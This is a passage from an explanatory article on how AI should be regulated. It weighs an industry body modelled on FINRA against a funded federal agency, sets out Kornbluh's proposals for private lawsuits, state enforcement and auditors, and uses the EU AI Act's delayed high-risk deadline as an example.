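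Several company leaders would prefer an industry body. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one modelled on FINRA, which oversees US stockbrokers, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised the idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart reply that FINRA works only because it enforces federal law and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. They want Congress to create an expert agency for AI and related technology.

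Kornbluh wants a new AI agency to have its own source of money, like the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its budget from the Fed. This protects the agency's budget from Congress, but its own head can still refuse the money. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, a Trump appointee, declined to draw the next installment. Kornbluh also points out that the Supreme Court has let presidents dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will, so the AI agency would probably start with much less independence than the Fed.

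She would therefore let others enforce the rules too. Citizens could sue, as they can under environmental laws, and state attorneys general could enforce federal requirements. A company could no longer escape a rule by persuading one administration to ignore it. Lawsuits are too slow to stop a dangerous release next week, but a company deciding whether to prepare for a deadline has to consider every possible plaintiff. Some states have also begun to use private auditors. Illinois will soon require leading developers to hire them, and California will designate and oversee the organizations that do such checks.

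The AI Act shows a weakness in Kornbluh's proposal for defaults that apply automatically when agencies miss their deadlines. The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026 whether or not the standards existed, so legislators changed the date. Even if a default binds an agency, the legislature that wrote it can remove it, and is more likely to do so the more burdensome the default looks as the date approaches. The EU might have kept its deadline with a milder default, such as a duty to register high-risk systems, keep records of their decisions and report serious failures until the standards were ready.
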